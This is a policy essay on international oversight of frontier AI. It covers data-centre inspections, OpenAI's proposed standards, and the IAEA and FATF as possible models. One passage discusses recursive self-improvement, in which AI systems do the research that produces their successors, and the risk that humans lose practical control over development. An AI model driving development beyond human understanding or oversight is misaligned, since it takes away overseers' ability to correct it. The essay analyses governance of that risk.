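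Verification requires the right to inspect data centres. Satellite images and electricity use can reveal a large data centre without anyone's permission, but they don't show whether its chips are being used to train a new model or to answer customers' questions. The countries behind the Call could grant inspectors access on their own territory, and should if they want the idea taken seriously. They have little of the world's computing power, so these inspections would mainly test the procedure rather than oversee the industry.

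### What OpenAI proposed

OpenAI's *Building standards for the next phase of AI*, released on 21 September, proposes a mechanism to make national and international standards for frontier models compatible, as well as common measurements and protocols for reporting incidents. Its final section argues that the United States should lead.

The main concern is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the research that produces their successors. OpenAI warns that people could lose practical control over development if they no longer understood that research. It says that fully autonomous self-improvement is not happening yet and that nobody should pursue it until it is safe. The standards would measure progress towards it, define levels of human oversight that trigger an immediate review if breached, and set common thresholds for reporting incidents. However, the first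 goal OpenAI states on the same page is to build an automated AI researcher. It is proposing rules for its own main project, which it would understand far better than anyone applying the rules.

According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει διεθνή πρότυπα ασφάλειας για τα προηγμένα μοντέλα AI* (2026), each government would decide whether and how to put OpenAI's proposed standards into its own law, and OpenAI does not intend them as a system of licensing, mandatory pre-release testing or model approval. The work would build on the existing network of safety institutes. That would keep the plan within the first few rows of the table above, and a secretariat could start on it quickly. The privacy guidelines also worked this way, providing a common text that depended on pressure from others.

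The September plan is narrower than the company's suggestions from earlier in the year. In May Lehane floated a body that could resemble the International Atomic Energy Agency and include China, though the White House was unlikely to welcome it, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Floats Idea of Global AI Governance Body With US, China* (2026). In July Sam Altman wrote that an American-led forum could act as a check on the laboratories and on commercial pressure to race, as SiliconANGLE (2026) reported. The partner countries the company named by September included Australia, Kenya and India, but not China.

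The plan's weakest assumption is that the United States will lead. Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI calls on US to lead efforts for global frontier AI standards* quotes OpenAI's warning that without American leadership, the country will watch "a fragmented, uneven, and conflict-ridden system" develop. The warning is a shrewd appeal to an administration that likes to lead. But Trump's UN speech, a day after the plan appeared, suggests that he would accept nothing stronger than technical standards without legal force, and OpenAI may have designed its plan with that in mind.

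### The comparison with the atomic energy agency

Altman and Norway's prime minister both use the IAEA as a model. The agency opened in 1957 and kept working through the Cold War. Its appeal is that rivals who were building nuclear weapons against each other still supported a common inspectorate.

The nuclear powers supported nuclear inspections largely because they applied to other countries. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons must accept inspections of all their nuclear material. The five recognised nuclear powers have no such duty and open only the civilian sites they choose. Under the same system for AI, inspectors would examine Canada and Kenya thoroughly while the United States and China decided what to show, which is the reverse of what the Call's signatories need.

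Nuclear inspectors also have physical material to measure. The IAEA treats about 8 kilograms of plutonium as enough for a bomb, and its staff weigh material, seal containers and install cameras. An AI model, by contrast, is a file that someone can copy in hours. Counting chips is more promising, since training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of them in buildings that are hard to hide. But better methods let developers reach a given ability with fewer chips each year, so a chip limit set in 2027 could be far too loose by 2030. Inspectors would need to keep revising it, and each revision would reopen the negotiations.

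Inspectors with strong legal rights may still miss things. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s while the IAEA inspected its declared sites, and governments negotiated wider powers for the inspectors only after 1991. Defenders of the comparison can fairly reply that the agency improved because it already existed, with trained staff and a legal basis to build on. But the same history suggests that binding rules can take a long time, since thirteen years passed between the agency's opening and the treaty that made its inspections compulsory for most countries.

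The IAEA also has a less prominent role that is closer to what an AI body could do soon. It writes reactor safety standards, which are generally not binding on states, and sends expert teams to governments that invite them. National regulators then copy much of the standards into their own rules.

Altman's list of models also included financial standards, and FATF may be a more practical model than the IAEA. FATF has no treaty and no right to inspect premises. It relies on evaluators from other governments, published ratings and banks that charge more for risk. Insurers, cloud providers and public buyers could play the banks' role for AI by charging more for an AI model that lacks a credible outside evaluation, or by declining to use it. This pressure would probably be weakest on the largest American developers, as FATF's is on the United States.
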